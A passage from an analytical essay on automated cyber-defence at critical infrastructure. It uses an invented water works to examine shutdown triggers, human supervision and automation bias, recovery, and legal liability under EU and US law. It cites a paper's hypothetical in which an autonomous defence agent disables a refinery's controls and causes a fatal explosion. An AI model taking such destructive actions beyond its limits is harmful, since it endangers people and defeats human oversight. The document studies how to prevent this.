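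A faulty update, not a false alarm, caused the outage, and Kang and colleagues explicitly decline to count it as a mistaken containment. It is relevant because one supplier's error can disable many organisations within minutes, before any of them can share what they are seeing. A better trigger would not have helped. The threshold for individual alarms does not account for such failures, so a utility should include their expected harm when it decides whether to install the software at all.

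The water works could try each update on a spare machine first, and keep the trip logic on separate equipment that rarely needs updating. The pump would then keep running under its ordinary controller if the defence software crashed. Testing delays updates, so the software may be unable to recognise a new attack for a few days, but the delay is reasonable for software that can interrupt a city's water treatment.

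Ligo, Kott and Linkov (2021) raised the wider problem in *Autonomous Cyberdefense Introduces Risk*, three years before the outage. Their paper is about software agents that choose and carry out their own responses. In one example, an agent at an oil refinery responds to an attack, accidentally disables critical controls and causes an explosion that kills people living nearby. In that case, *C* could be as large as *L*, and no realistic alarm would justify the response.

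In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent*, Kott (2023) likens an autonomous cyber-defence agent to a robot that has to carry a chain saw. He accepts that designers can't eliminate the risk, and wants users to weigh the harm the agent might do against the losses if it does not act. The threshold rule expresses the same comparison in numbers. Kott doubts that a person who intervenes during a fast response will usually improve it. He wants people to shape the agent beforehand through its goals, training data and constraints, and to adjust these after observing what it does.

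This approach requires good information about how the agent's actions affect a plant. In *Trade-off Analysis of Operational Technologies to Advance Cyber Resilience*, Rieger, Ivans and colleagues (2022) warn that a response such as rerouting network traffic may limit an attack but destabilise the process, for example if it delays readings and a controller acts on old data. They propose testing responses by connecting real control equipment to an emulated plant. A tool they call a "buzzer" would then try many combinations of responses against different attacks and check whether the plant stayed stable.

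Rieger and colleagues, at Idaho National Laboratory, describe the method but report no results. A successful test would let the water works replace its assumed 80 per cent for *r* with a measured figure, and improve its estimate of the $200,000 cost of a stop. The assumption of one attack in ten years would remain a guess, so the works would do well to choose a trigger that still makes sense if the true rate is one in five years or one in fifty.

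## Whether people can supervise and restart what software has stopped

Even a well-chosen trigger will sometimes stop a plant unnecessarily, and human-on-the-loop oversight relies on a person to notice and correct the mistake. In the October sequence at the invented water works, the alarm sounds at 03:12:00 and the pump stops at 03:12:05, which is too soon for anyone to veto the stop. The supervisor's real control comes during the next 12 hours, while customers draw on the tanks and the supervisor works out whether the stop was right and gets treatment running again.

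A person who must approve a stop before it happens needs the same attention, knowledge of the plant and willingness to disagree with a machine as a person who reviews it afterwards. Evidence about one kind of oversight is therefore relevant to the other.

### What automation leaves people to do

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to operators. In an automated plant, operators are left mostly to watch the machinery and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that better automation makes both jobs harder.

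Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while inexperienced ones made it oscillate around the target. A former expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a beginner, and will usually have to take over when something is already wrong. Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Those who ran processes by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out. A supervisor whom the software wakes at home at 03:12 would lack the knowledge that one on duty at the water works would have.

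In experiments that Norman Mackworth published in 1950, even highly motivated people could not stay attentive to a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm helps, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has failed. Bainbridge calls it "an impossible task" to monitor software that decides faster than a person and takes more into account, because the person can't check its reasoning as it happens, only whether the result looks acceptable.

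Her paper is an argument based on other people's experiments. She recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. A person can stop the process if it can wait several minutes while they work out what is happening. If a failure takes only seconds, the plant needs a reliable automatic response, and if none exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. By this reasoning, the water works could leave the decision to stop to a supervisor on site, who would have up to 20 minutes.

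### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In semi-automatic mode, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew (Defense Science Board, 2005). The two incidents made up 18 per cent of Patriot's engagements, a rate the US Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

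The Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software, an approach suited to a heavy missile attack. In Iraq, there were nine enemy missiles and 41,000 coalition flights, so even a very low error rate put friendly aircraft at risk. To catch such errors, crews had to keep track of everything in the air. Some of the skills for this had "atrophied" because training had focused on ballistic missiles for 12 years, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

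John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the system since the late 1970s, adds in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. He had warned about this mode in 1992. After the shootdowns, a general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

The second shootdown happened even though the Army had added a human approval step. After the loss of the Tornado, units put their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before anything fired, but the automatic mode stayed on. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and the officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. In automatic mode a ready launcher fires, so the officer had unintentionally given approval, and one of the launchers destroyed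 the F-18.

Other failures contributed. The Defense Science Board found that the system for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly and that Patriot units were often cut off from other radars' data. An Army board of inquiry concluded that the officer had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, but Hawley dismisses this conclusion as hindsight. Patriot also engaged all nine enemy missiles, none of which did damage. The automation worked well for most of its targets, but human supervision failed in the few cases where it was needed.

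A similar accident could happen at the water works. Suppose an engineer disables the automatic trip for maintenance, and an unusual login sets off an alarm that is still active when the engineer switches the trip back on. The pump could then stop at once. To prevent this, the screen should show the alarm and require a separate decision before the pump stops.

### What security analysts do with a machine's advice

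People who rely too much on automated output may act on wrong advice, or miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. Psychologists call this automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the size of the effect varies with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

The best measurement in a security team comes from James Bono's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025), a trial at Microsoft, which sells the AI tool tested. Each of the 167 professional analysts sorted 25 suspicious emails into malicious and harmless. One group worked without AI, and another saw the AI's verdicts and reasons. The AI had judged every email in the collection correctly, so Bono introduced errors by reversing some verdicts and attaching plausible explanations.

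| False verdict from the AI | Analysts who got it wrong with AI | Analysts who got it wrong without AI |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious email is harmless | 46% | 17% |
| A harmless email is malicious | 54% | 48% |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. Bono had told the analysts with AI that about 5 per cent of the AI's "harmless" verdicts were wrong. Each of them had exactly one wrongly cleared email among twenty, and nearly half still missed it. The order of the emails may explain part of the gap, because the AI group saw these emails later on average.

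In the vendor's own trial, analysts who reviewed only the emails that the AI had called malicious found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. The trial supports Bono's conclusion that people should skip the emails the AI has cleared, since reviewing them adds little.

For a shutdown request, the second row of the table matters more because it covers false accusations. The AI didn't significantly worsen the analysts' judgement of these, but they accepted about half of them with or without it. They also rejected 12 per cent of the AI's correct accusations. Suppose the supervisor at the water works did as well as the analysts and, as in the earlier illustration, a stop costs $200,000 and stopping one real attack in ten years averts $16 million in losses.

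| Over ten years, compared with an automatic stop | One indicator, 120 false alarms | Two indicators, 6 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Needless stops that approval prevents | 55 | About 3 |
| Money that this saves | $11 million | $0.6 million |
| Expected loss from refusing a real alarm | $1.9 million | $1.9 million |

With the noisy alarm, approval saves far more than it loses, but with the better alarm it saves more than it loses only if the supervisor refuses fewer than about 3.5 per cent of real requests. A plant supervisor could do better than the analysts, who worked from a folder of files about each email, because the supervisor can ring the vendor and test the water. But the supervisor would have to make those checks before approving, and they take time.

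Analysts disagreed with the AI more often in a field study at a university's security centre. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) followed six experienced analysts who used an AI assistant on 108 real alerts. The analysts reused at least part of the assistant's text on 91 per cent of the alerts but kept its verdict on only 67 per cent. On 34 alerts, they deleted its recommended action without adding another. Local knowledge explains some of this. Analysts closed as harmless 26 alerts on which the assistant gave no firm verdict, and 15 of these were of a single type that students often caused by running their own devices.

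The same analysts never added an action that the assistant had not recommended. Perhaps no other action was needed, or perhaps the analysts overlooked the same things the assistant did. Banstola and colleagues had no independent assessment of the verdicts, so they can't tell which. Managers had also chosen the more experienced analysts, who decided for themselves when to use the tool.

People can also distrust machines too much. In an aircraft-identification experiment reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), 1,592 members of the public followed wrong advice in 9 per cent of trials. They rejected correct advice more often, as did a comparison group of cadets at the US Military Academy. A supervisor with the same tendency might restart a pump that the software had correctly stopped.

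People can also check software less over time. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a team whose members at first verified every suggestion from an AI assistant, then intervened only when necessary as their trust grew. This saves effort if the assistant stays accurate, but an outside observer would see the same change if the team were becoming complacent.

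An approver who is less accurate than the software can still help by supplying information the software lacks. *SIR-Bench* (2026) reports that an AI agent recognised 97.1 per cent of real attacks and dismissed 73.4 per cent of false alarms. It puts typical figures for analysts under time pressure at 85 to 90 per cent for real attacks and 70 to 80 per cent for false alarms. Such an analyst adds little by rereading the same logs, but a shift supervisor may know that the vendor's engineer is staying in a hotel that night, which could explain a login from an unfamiliar location.

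None of these studies asked a plant supervisor to approve stopping a pump. Even for ordinary security work, *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) describes evidence on how alert presentation changes analysts' decisions as "scant". The studies still give good reason to doubt that an approval recorded at 03:15 shows that the supervisor reviewed the evidence. A tired supervisor who has approved the last ten requests may approve the eleventh without reading any of it.

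### Establishing what happened and restarting

After a stop, managers want to restart quickly, while investigators want time to find the cause. Staff may not even know whether it was an attack or a breakdown. An earlier NIST publication, *Digital Forensics and Incident Response (DFIR) Framework for Operational Technology (OT)* (Salfati and Pease, 2022), describes two opposite mistakes. Staff who treat every fault as a possible attack wear out the response team with false alarms, while those who treat every fault as routine miss the early stages of real attacks, as apparently happened after the first trip at the Saudi petrochemical plant.

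The most detailed public walk-through of recovery is *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack*, a NIST draft from May 2026. Powell, Pease and colleagues (2026) staged three simulated attacks on a small production line with a conveyor and a robot. The system owner had approved the responses before any attack, but people still chose which to use and carried them out.

In one scripted attack, an intruder with a stolen password changes the conveyor's product setting while the factory is unstaffed. The operator arrives to find parts all over the floor. Management blames the operator and, after it happens again, issues a formal reprimand because camera footage shows the operator touching the control screen. An engineer discovers only on the third morning that the setting has been changing out of hours. The engineer sets up an alarm for connections to the controller. When it detects the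 intruder, the operator presses a button that isolates the line. The response plan also permits a shutdown, but the team keeps production going from the local screens.

The table combines steps from the three simulations and applies them to the water works.

| Step | In NIST's laboratory | At the water works |
|---|---|---|
| Establish what happened | Staff match recordings of remote sessions to the times when the setting changed | Staff ask the vendor about the login and compare the gateway's records with the history of the dose |
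| Check the controllers | Staff reset the controller, reload its program from protected storage and compare checksums | Staff do the same for both controllers, then check every set point |
| Check the readings | An engineer looks through past readings for abnormal operation | Staff test samples with a hand-held kit and compare the results with the chlorine sensor |
| Decide to restart | The incident commander declares the incident over, and operations, maintenance and engineering staff plan the return | The plant manager decides, once the security lead confirms that the intruder is out |
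| Restore in stages | The line restarts while still cut off from the office, and staff reconnect other equipment later | Treatment restarts under local control, then staff reconnect the server and finally the vendor's gateway |

A checksum is a short code computed from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file. Comparing checksums would not have revealed the attack on the conveyor, because the intruder only chose a setting the program already allowed and didn't alter the program itself. Tripling the chlorine dose could also leave the controller's program unchanged. Staff therefore need a trusted record of the settings as well as the program. The NIST team started recording the product setting only after the trouble began.

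Powell and colleagues allow about four hours for replacing and checking the controller's program. That is less than the 12 hours of water the water works has stored, but it excludes the days of investigation beforehand. Forensic investigators had also taken the team's engineering computer, so the team needed a new one and had to transfer the software licence to it. A utility with only one computer that can program its controllers may be unable to restart while investigators are examining that computer.

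In the NIST simulations, the operations manager serves as incident commander, and a safety officer joins the team in two of the three. Salfati and Pease warn that unclear authority can cause failures during an incident. At the water works, the plant manager and the security lead should each be able to block a restart, because the manager knows whether the water is safe and the security lead knows whether the intruder might return. A committee too slow to stop an attack may be quick enough to decide on a restart, because the tanks allow hours instead of minutes.

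The NIST exercise can't show how often such a recovery would succeed. The attacks were simulated, the team had a plan and working backups, and a conveyor is much less dangerous to restart than a chemical process. None of the three attacks falsified a sensor reading, so the exercise didn't test the sampling step for the water works.

### Can software handle the recovery too?

Some recovery is already automatic. *Evaluating autonomous self-healing against persistent cyber-attacks*, a November 2026 paper by researchers at the Dutch organisation TNO, describes experiments with software that restores a web application after a break-in. The software shuts down the affected container, a packaged copy of a program with everything it needs to run, and starts a clean one. It detected the attacks in three to four seconds on average and took another nine to ten seconds to restart the container. In all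 20 runs, with two successive attacks in each, the restart removed the malicious code.

The tests were narrow, using attack scripts that the researchers wrote by hand rather than the AI agent they plan to add. The researchers used a mathematical model to calculate that at least three of four copies of the application could stay available on average under repeated attack, but they didn't run four copies in the experiment. After five restarts, the underlying platform began delaying further ones. The weakness that let the attacker in also remained, so attack and restart could continue indefinitely.

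TNO did not test a physical process. A clean container can replace a compromised one completely, but restarting a dosing controller doesn't remove overdosed water from the pipe. The model's four copies share the work, whereas the water works has a single treatment line. A restart can also destroy evidence that investigators need, and TNO is working on ways to capture that evidence before a restart.

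Software could still save the water works a lot of time by rebuilding the supervisory server, comparing both controllers' programs and settings with trusted copies, and gathering the gateway's records before anyone arrives. Staff would then have to check the water and decide whether to open the outlet valve. The TNO researchers want a supervisor to be able to switch their software instantly to "monitor and log only" and to undo its changes.

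### What would make supervision real

A utility can test whether its supervisors exercise judgement by giving them some requests that they ought to refuse. If the correct response in every drill is to press the same button, people learn only to press it. Some drills should require the supervisor to reverse a stop and others to leave it in place, and several should happen at night. The false requests should be made on a simulator, because Bainbridge warns that operators would stop trusting the real system if it were made to fail more often to keep them alert. The results would also help to estimate the override probability, the chance that a qualified person steps in on time.

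Displays should make the evidence easy to check. In the first four weeks of the university study, analysts used the AI assistant on three alerts. After the researchers added screenshots from the original sources, the analysts used it on 105 alerts in about nine weeks, though other things changed too. Written explanations are less dependable. Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) finds that they can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice also reduces over-reliance. The water works could show the supervisor the login, the command and the flow of chlorine, and ask for a judgement before showing the software's recommendation. Bainbridge supports wiring the main readings directly to their displays, which would keep the readings visible if the server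 failed or an intruder controlled it.

Besides the pump's power switch, the supervisor needs a control that stops the defence software from acting further. This control should not depend on a network or account that an intruder may have taken over. The TNO researchers learned that parts of their own defence needed separate logins and permissions to keep an attacker from exploiting those parts. Labels on the controls should describe the physical result, such as "stop chlorine pump", because a person can misread which machine state a word like "ready" refers to.

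Staff also need practice running the plant by hand. Bainbridge suggests a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that isn't possible. At the water works, operators could set the dose themselves for half an hour while the controller still blocked unsafe values. A simple simulator can teach operators how the process behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn to react quickly and accurately. No simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so training should include diagnosing unfamiliar problems as well as following procedures. New staff need the most practice, because they have never run the plant without automation.

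## Who answers for a wrong shutdown or a late approval

When an unnecessary shutdown leaves a city without water, or a slow approval lets contaminated water through, customers will want to know who was responsible. One party may have to explain the decision, another take the blame and a third pay for the damage. Two invented cases at the water works show how hard it can be to decide who should do which. In both, an outside security contractor monitors the alarms, the software vendor supplies the defence software, and engineers from a separate equipment vendor log in through the gateway.

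### Software stops the supply on a false alarm

In September, the software vendor issues an update that misreads the units in some remote commands. One night in October, an engineer from the equipment vendor logs in and makes a small, correct change to the chlorine dose, but has forgotten to book the work. The software reads the new dose as far above the approved range, finds no booked maintenance and stops the pump. The tanks are half full and hold enough water for six hours. Staff need nine hours to confirm that the controllers are sound and restart treatment, so customers have no water for three hours.

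| Who | What they could have known | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Staff had never practised a restart after an automatic stop | Paid for a rehearsal before allowing software to stop the pump |
| Plant manager | Half-full tanks last only six hours | Set a higher minimum level in the March agreement |
| Shift operator | The chlorine reading was normal when the pump stopped | Reported the reading at once, but not vetoed a stop that took five seconds |
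| Security contractor | The same update had caused false alarms at another client | Warned the plant manager, who could have suspended automatic stops |
| Software vendor | Nobody had tested the update with this type of controller | Tested it, or withdrawn it after the first complaint |

Of the five, only the operator was at the plant that night, and the operator had the least influence over what happened because the others had made the important choices weeks or months earlier.

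### A committee approves the stop too late

In the second case, the water works allows its software only to give advice and requires a committee to approve any stop. An intruder triples the dose at minute 16, and the alarm sounds at minute 20. The overdosed water reaches the outlet valve at minute 36, but the committee's stop takes effect only at minute 65. Overdosed water therefore flows into the tanks for 29 minutes, and several customers fall ill.

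| Who | What they could have known | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Approval had taken 45 minutes in a drill in June | Given the person on shift authority to stop the pump |
| Plant manager | Wrongly dosed water reaches the valve in 20 minutes | Compared this with the drill and asked the board to change the procedure |
| Shift operator | The screen showed a tripled dose | Cut power to the pump, if the rules allowed it |
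| Security contractor | The login was almost certainly hostile | Rung the control room directly instead of working down a call list |
| Software vendor | Its product could have stopped the pump within a minute | Little more, if it had explained this option and its error rate honestly |

Investigators of the false alarm can start with a recorded command and trace it back to the update. In the late approval, they find 45 minutes in which nobody acted, and each committee member can claim to have been waiting for another. The late approval does more harm, but individuals can more easily avoid blame for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible.

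### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly answer for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. The maker and owner of a machine that keeps learning may be able to do neither. The machine can't take responsibility itself, so nobody can justly answer for what it did.

His argument applies best to an AI agent that composes its own response during an attack. It is weaker for the false alarm, because people specified the shutdown in advance and an ordinary programming error triggered it. Each of the five could have acted differently, so investigators would have too many candidates for blame, each with a partial excuse.

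In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on a human operator who had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but the control room indicator showed only that the valve had been commanded to close. Much of the blame fell on the operators.

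The same pattern appears at the Polish heat company, which first blamed engineers for its stopped turbine, and in NIST's scripted attack, where the conveyor operator was reprimanded. At the water works, the easiest explanation after the false alarm would be that the operator should have restarted treatment sooner.

The pattern isn't universal. Colonial's chief executive answered to Congress for the pipeline shutdown, although a control-room supervisor had ordered it. Blaming an operator is also sometimes fair. In the late-approval case, the operator had 16 minutes and a power switch. An operator who had authority under the rules to use the switch would be at fault for not acting. But if the rules reserved the decision for the committee, blaming the operator would protect the people who wrote the rules.

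### Responsibility accepted in advance

Supporters of pre-authorised response reply that there is no accountability gap, because whoever authorises the response in advance is accountable for it. The plant manager who signed the March agreement chose the pump, the conditions and the minimum tank level. A manager who has run a learned trigger for months without letting it act can estimate how often it will be wrong, though not when, and can answer for accepting that rate.

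A board that makes staff wait for a committee's approval has also made a decision in advance, and the June drill showed what that decision would lead to. The need for approval therefore explains what the staff did that night, but it doesn't excuse the board.

This is a good reply as long as the authoriser knew what they were approving and could have refused. The September update weakens it, because the product that stopped the pump was no longer quite the one the manager had approved in March. An authorisation should therefore lapse, or at least come up for review, when the software changes in a way that affects the trigger. The signature could also create a new crumple zone. A plant manager who signs limits drafted by the vendor, with no budget to test them and under pressure from the board, takes on responsibility without much control.

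### What European law requires of management

The EU's main cybersecurity law for essential services is the NIS2 directive of 2022, which covers suppliers of drinking water but generally exempts small organisations. Under Article 21, an organisation must take appropriate and proportionate measures to manage cyber risk, including handling incidents and keeping the service running. Article 20 requires its management body to approve these measures, oversee them and take training, and allows its members to be held liable for infringements. For the most important organisations, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

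The directive favours neither automatic action nor human approval. A board could breach it by permitting an automatic stop that nobody had rehearsed, or by keeping an approval procedure that had already proved too slow. A bad outcome alone wouldn't prove a breach, because the directive requires only appropriate and proportionate measures. Each member state applies the directive through its own law, and the directive doesn't change national rules on the liability of public institutions and officials. A director's personal liability may therefore depend on the country and on whether a town owns the water works.

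### When the AI Act applies to a shutdown

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed the start of these duties for critical infrastructure from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, systems already in use by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must comply by August 2030.

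Once they apply, the Act's rules on human oversight will fit human-on-the-loop operation fairly well. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that supervisors be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, and override or reverse its output. They also need a stop button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state". The article doesn't require a person to approve each action beforehand. Staff can only reverse a five-second trip after it happens, so an untested restart procedure could be a legal problem as well as a practical one. Makers still lack an agreed way to show that their oversight is adequate. Only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month.

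It is less clear whether the Act covers cyber defence at all. Recital 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes components intended "solely for cybersecurity purposes" from the safety components of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of examples linked to its draft guidelines, shows how this exclusion might apply. It classes software that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about shutdown procedures as high-risk, but not software that monitors a grid's communication networks, alerts security staff and operates independently of the grid's control equipment.

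An AI alarm that stops the dosing pump is closer to the second example. Under Regulation 2026/1744, a safety function must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, and the alarm stops the pump to protect customers from overdosed water. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) notes that the draft guidelines count triggering a safe stop as a safety function for AI in regulated products, which enters the high-risk class by a separate route. The guidelines were still a draft in the latest versions of these texts, so this reading could change.

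The vendor decides its product's purpose and might describe it as cybersecurity only. But if the water works then wired the alarm to the pump, Article 25 of the Act could make the water works the provider of a high-risk system, with a provider's much heavier duties.

A trip that follows only rules written by people is also generally not an AI system under the Act, so a fixed dose limit would fall outside it even if it stopped the pump by mistake. McCann FitzGerald reads the draft guidelines as covering only organisations that their government has formally designated as critical. On that reading, the same product could be high-risk at one water works and not at another.

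In the late-approval case, the software only gave advice. If its sole purpose was to alert security staff, the AI Act's high-risk rules would probably not apply, and the board's conduct would come under NIS2 and national law instead.

### Who can claim under the new product liability rules

The EU's new product liability directive, 2024/2853, explicitly treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the vendor was careless. Vendors remain liable for defects introduced by updates under their control. A vendor owes the injured person the same amount even if someone else, such as an intruder, contributed to the damage.

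The directive would do little for most people affected by the false alarm. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, mainly death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. Three hours without water doesn't qualify, although a patient injured because home dialysis stopped might have a claim. The water works couldn't use the directive to recover its own costs, so it would have to rely on its contract with the vendor, which may cap what the vendor pays.

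In the late-approval case, customers were injured, but the defence software worked as intended. Their claim would more likely be against the water works for responding slowly.

### What US law permits and protects

Gregg's *First Line of Defense* (2026) reports that attackers hit water and waste treatment facilities in at least seven US states in the last week of July 2026, including more than 30 facilities in Minnesota. She argues that private owners are the first line of defence, and that those who fail to prepare risk lawsuits, the dismissal of senior leaders and even bankruptcy.

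The most relevant federal statute is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It is best known for protecting companies that exchange information about threats. It also authorises companies to monitor networks and operate defensive measures, according to Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*.

The statute defines a defensive measure as an action or device that, when applied to an information system, detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected cyber threat. Closing the gateway would qualify, and stopping the pump through its controller probably would too, because information systems include industrial controllers. A suspected threat is enough, so a false alarm doesn't by itself make the response unauthorised. The definition excludes measures that destroy or substantially harm systems belonging to someone who hasn't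 consented. A company may act on its own systems, and a contractor may do so with the company's written consent.

The statute bars lawsuits over monitoring and over sharing or receiving threat information, as long as the company followed its terms. It permits companies to operate defensive measures but does not bar lawsuits over operating them. If the false alarm happened in the United States, a customer harmed by the loss of water could still sue for negligence under state law, subject to any immunity a public utility has. The statute gives no special protection for the late approval either. It creates no duty to act on threat information that a company receives, but it leaves any duty of care under state law unchanged.

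The future of the permission is also uncertain. The statute expired on 30 September 2025, and Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for several days before Congress renewed it to the end of September, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026). *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a further extension to 11 December. Banks, utilities and other industries want protection until 2035. But Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech. On 8 December, House lawmakers introduced a spending bill that would extend the law again (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*).

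A lapse would matter more to the security contractor than to the water works, because the water works hardly needs federal permission to switch off its own pump. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* warns that the market for providing security services to other companies "may collapse without these explicit authorizations". That seems pessimistic, since the lapses so far were short and contractors can rely on their clients' consent. But a contractor's lawyers might advise it to stop acting on clients' networks during a lapse, so the water works should decide beforehand who would take over.

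### Roles, evidence and seven conditions

Neither body of law specifies what a careful operator of automatic defence should be able to prove. Kang and colleagues, whose operating envelope for software came up earlier, propose a matrix that sets out each organisation's authority, its duty and the evidence it must keep.

| Organisation | Authority | Duty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user of the software, including its security supervisor | Hand control back to people, or halt the software | Write the envelope, approve high-impact actions, rehearse overrides and reversals | Versions of the envelope, records of drills, acknowledgements and halts |
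| The software vendor | Issue safety updates, withdraw faulty playbooks | Test the software within the envelope, disclose its limits, update it on time | Software versions, test reports |
| The security contractor | Hold actions that await approval, report incidents | Monitor to an agreed standard, preserve data, help investigators | Records of warnings passed on, performance reports |

After an incident, investigators use the rows to find which safeguard failed and who could have prevented or noticed the failure. For the false alarm, the vendor's test reports would show that the update was untested, and the contractor's records would show whether it passed on the warning from its other client.

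The matrix is less useful inside the water works because the board, the plant manager and the shift operator all belong in its first row, where blame is most likely to shift down to the operator. A utility that uses the matrix should split that row into three and record who had the power to change the envelope and who only worked under it.

Kang and colleagues add what they call a mitigation safe harbour. A safe harbour is normally a legal rule that protects people who meet set conditions. Theirs is only a way to organise evidence of due care, and they say plainly that it gives no automatic immunity. An organisation qualifies if it meets all seven conditions:

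1. It has a written, dated envelope and a list of forbidden actions.
2. People authorise high-impact actions in advance and can review them within a set time.
3. Independent testers have attacked the system, and the organisation has run it without letting it act.
4. Logs that nobody can secretly alter record what the software received, decided and did.
5. The organisation installs safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline.
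6. It has several ways to override the software, and rehearses overrides and reversals on a published schedule.
7. It reports incidents to the authorities after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

The water works could lose its safe harbour under the fifth condition if trying an update on a spare machine took longer than the vendor's deadline. None of the conditions sets a maximum rate of false alarms. The third requires a test but sets no pass mark, so an organisation could qualify with a trigger it knew to be poor.

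### A score for actions but not for delay

Kang and colleagues also propose a formula for how strongly an action counts against the organisation that used the software:

score = α × *E* + β × (1 − *P*) + γ × *F*

*E* is 1 if the action was outside the envelope and 0 if it was inside. *P* is again the override probability, the chance that a qualified person steps in on time. *F* is 1 if the organisation materially failed any of the seven conditions and 0 otherwise. Policymakers would set the weights α, β and γ. With all three at 1, scores run from 0 to 3.

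| Action, with all seven conditions met | *E* | 1 − *P* | *F* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the envelope, override probability 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Outside the envelope, override probability 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.8 |

Kang and colleagues intend the formula to organise an investigation, with a record to support each term. The second score doesn't mean 18 times the damages. They use the matrix for the vendor's and contractor's shares.

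The result depends heavily on the deadline for stepping in. If the deadline for the five-second trip at the water works is the moment the pump stops, *P* is 0 and the middle term is 1. If it is when the tanks run dry, *P* may be close to 1 and the term close to 0. A utility could improve its score just by choosing a later deadline, so the formula should use the end of the override window.

A more serious weakness is that the formula scores only actions taken. In the late-approval case, the committee eventually stopped the pump. This was an approved action under full human control, so it would score close to zero, even though overdosed water had been flowing into the tanks for 29 minutes. If the committee had never decided, there would have been no action to score. The formula therefore can't show that waiting for approval is the more responsible policy. Software that only gives advice doesn't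 need to meet the seven conditions, so an organisation that wanted an easy audit would have a reason to leave every decision to its committee.

The water works could correct this by keeping a separate record of each serious alarm, showing when it sounded, which approved responses were available, when the harm would occur and when somebody acted. A missed deadline would then need as much explanation as a wrong shutdown.

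### Logs, reports and insurance

Those records have to survive the attack. Kang and colleagues want the software to send its logs through a one-way link to storage that it can't rewrite. The logs should include the model version and the confidence behind each action, so investigators could connect the October stop to the September update. For the late approval, the software's log would show little more than an alarm and a recommendation. The useful evidence would be the phone records and a note of who knew what at each stage.

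Good records can also determine the outcome of a court case. Under the new EU product liability directive, a court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose evidence the court ordered it to produce. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, users of high-risk systems will generally have to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

NIS2 sets a reporting timetable close to the one in the seventh condition. It requires an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report a month after that. An incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe disruption to the service, among other grounds. A false trip that cuts off the water supply may therefore need reporting even though there was no attack. These reports would be valuable because other users of the same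 software could check for the same fault before it stopped their plants.

Insurance can pay for damage while arguments about blame continue. Kang and colleagues would require organisations that automate high-impact actions to show they can cover losses, but don't specify how much. They draw on driverless-car law, including Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which makes the insurer compensate the victim of a crash first and then lets it claim from whoever was responsible. A similar arrangement would suit customers of the water works, who have no way to find out whether the vendor or the manager was at fault.

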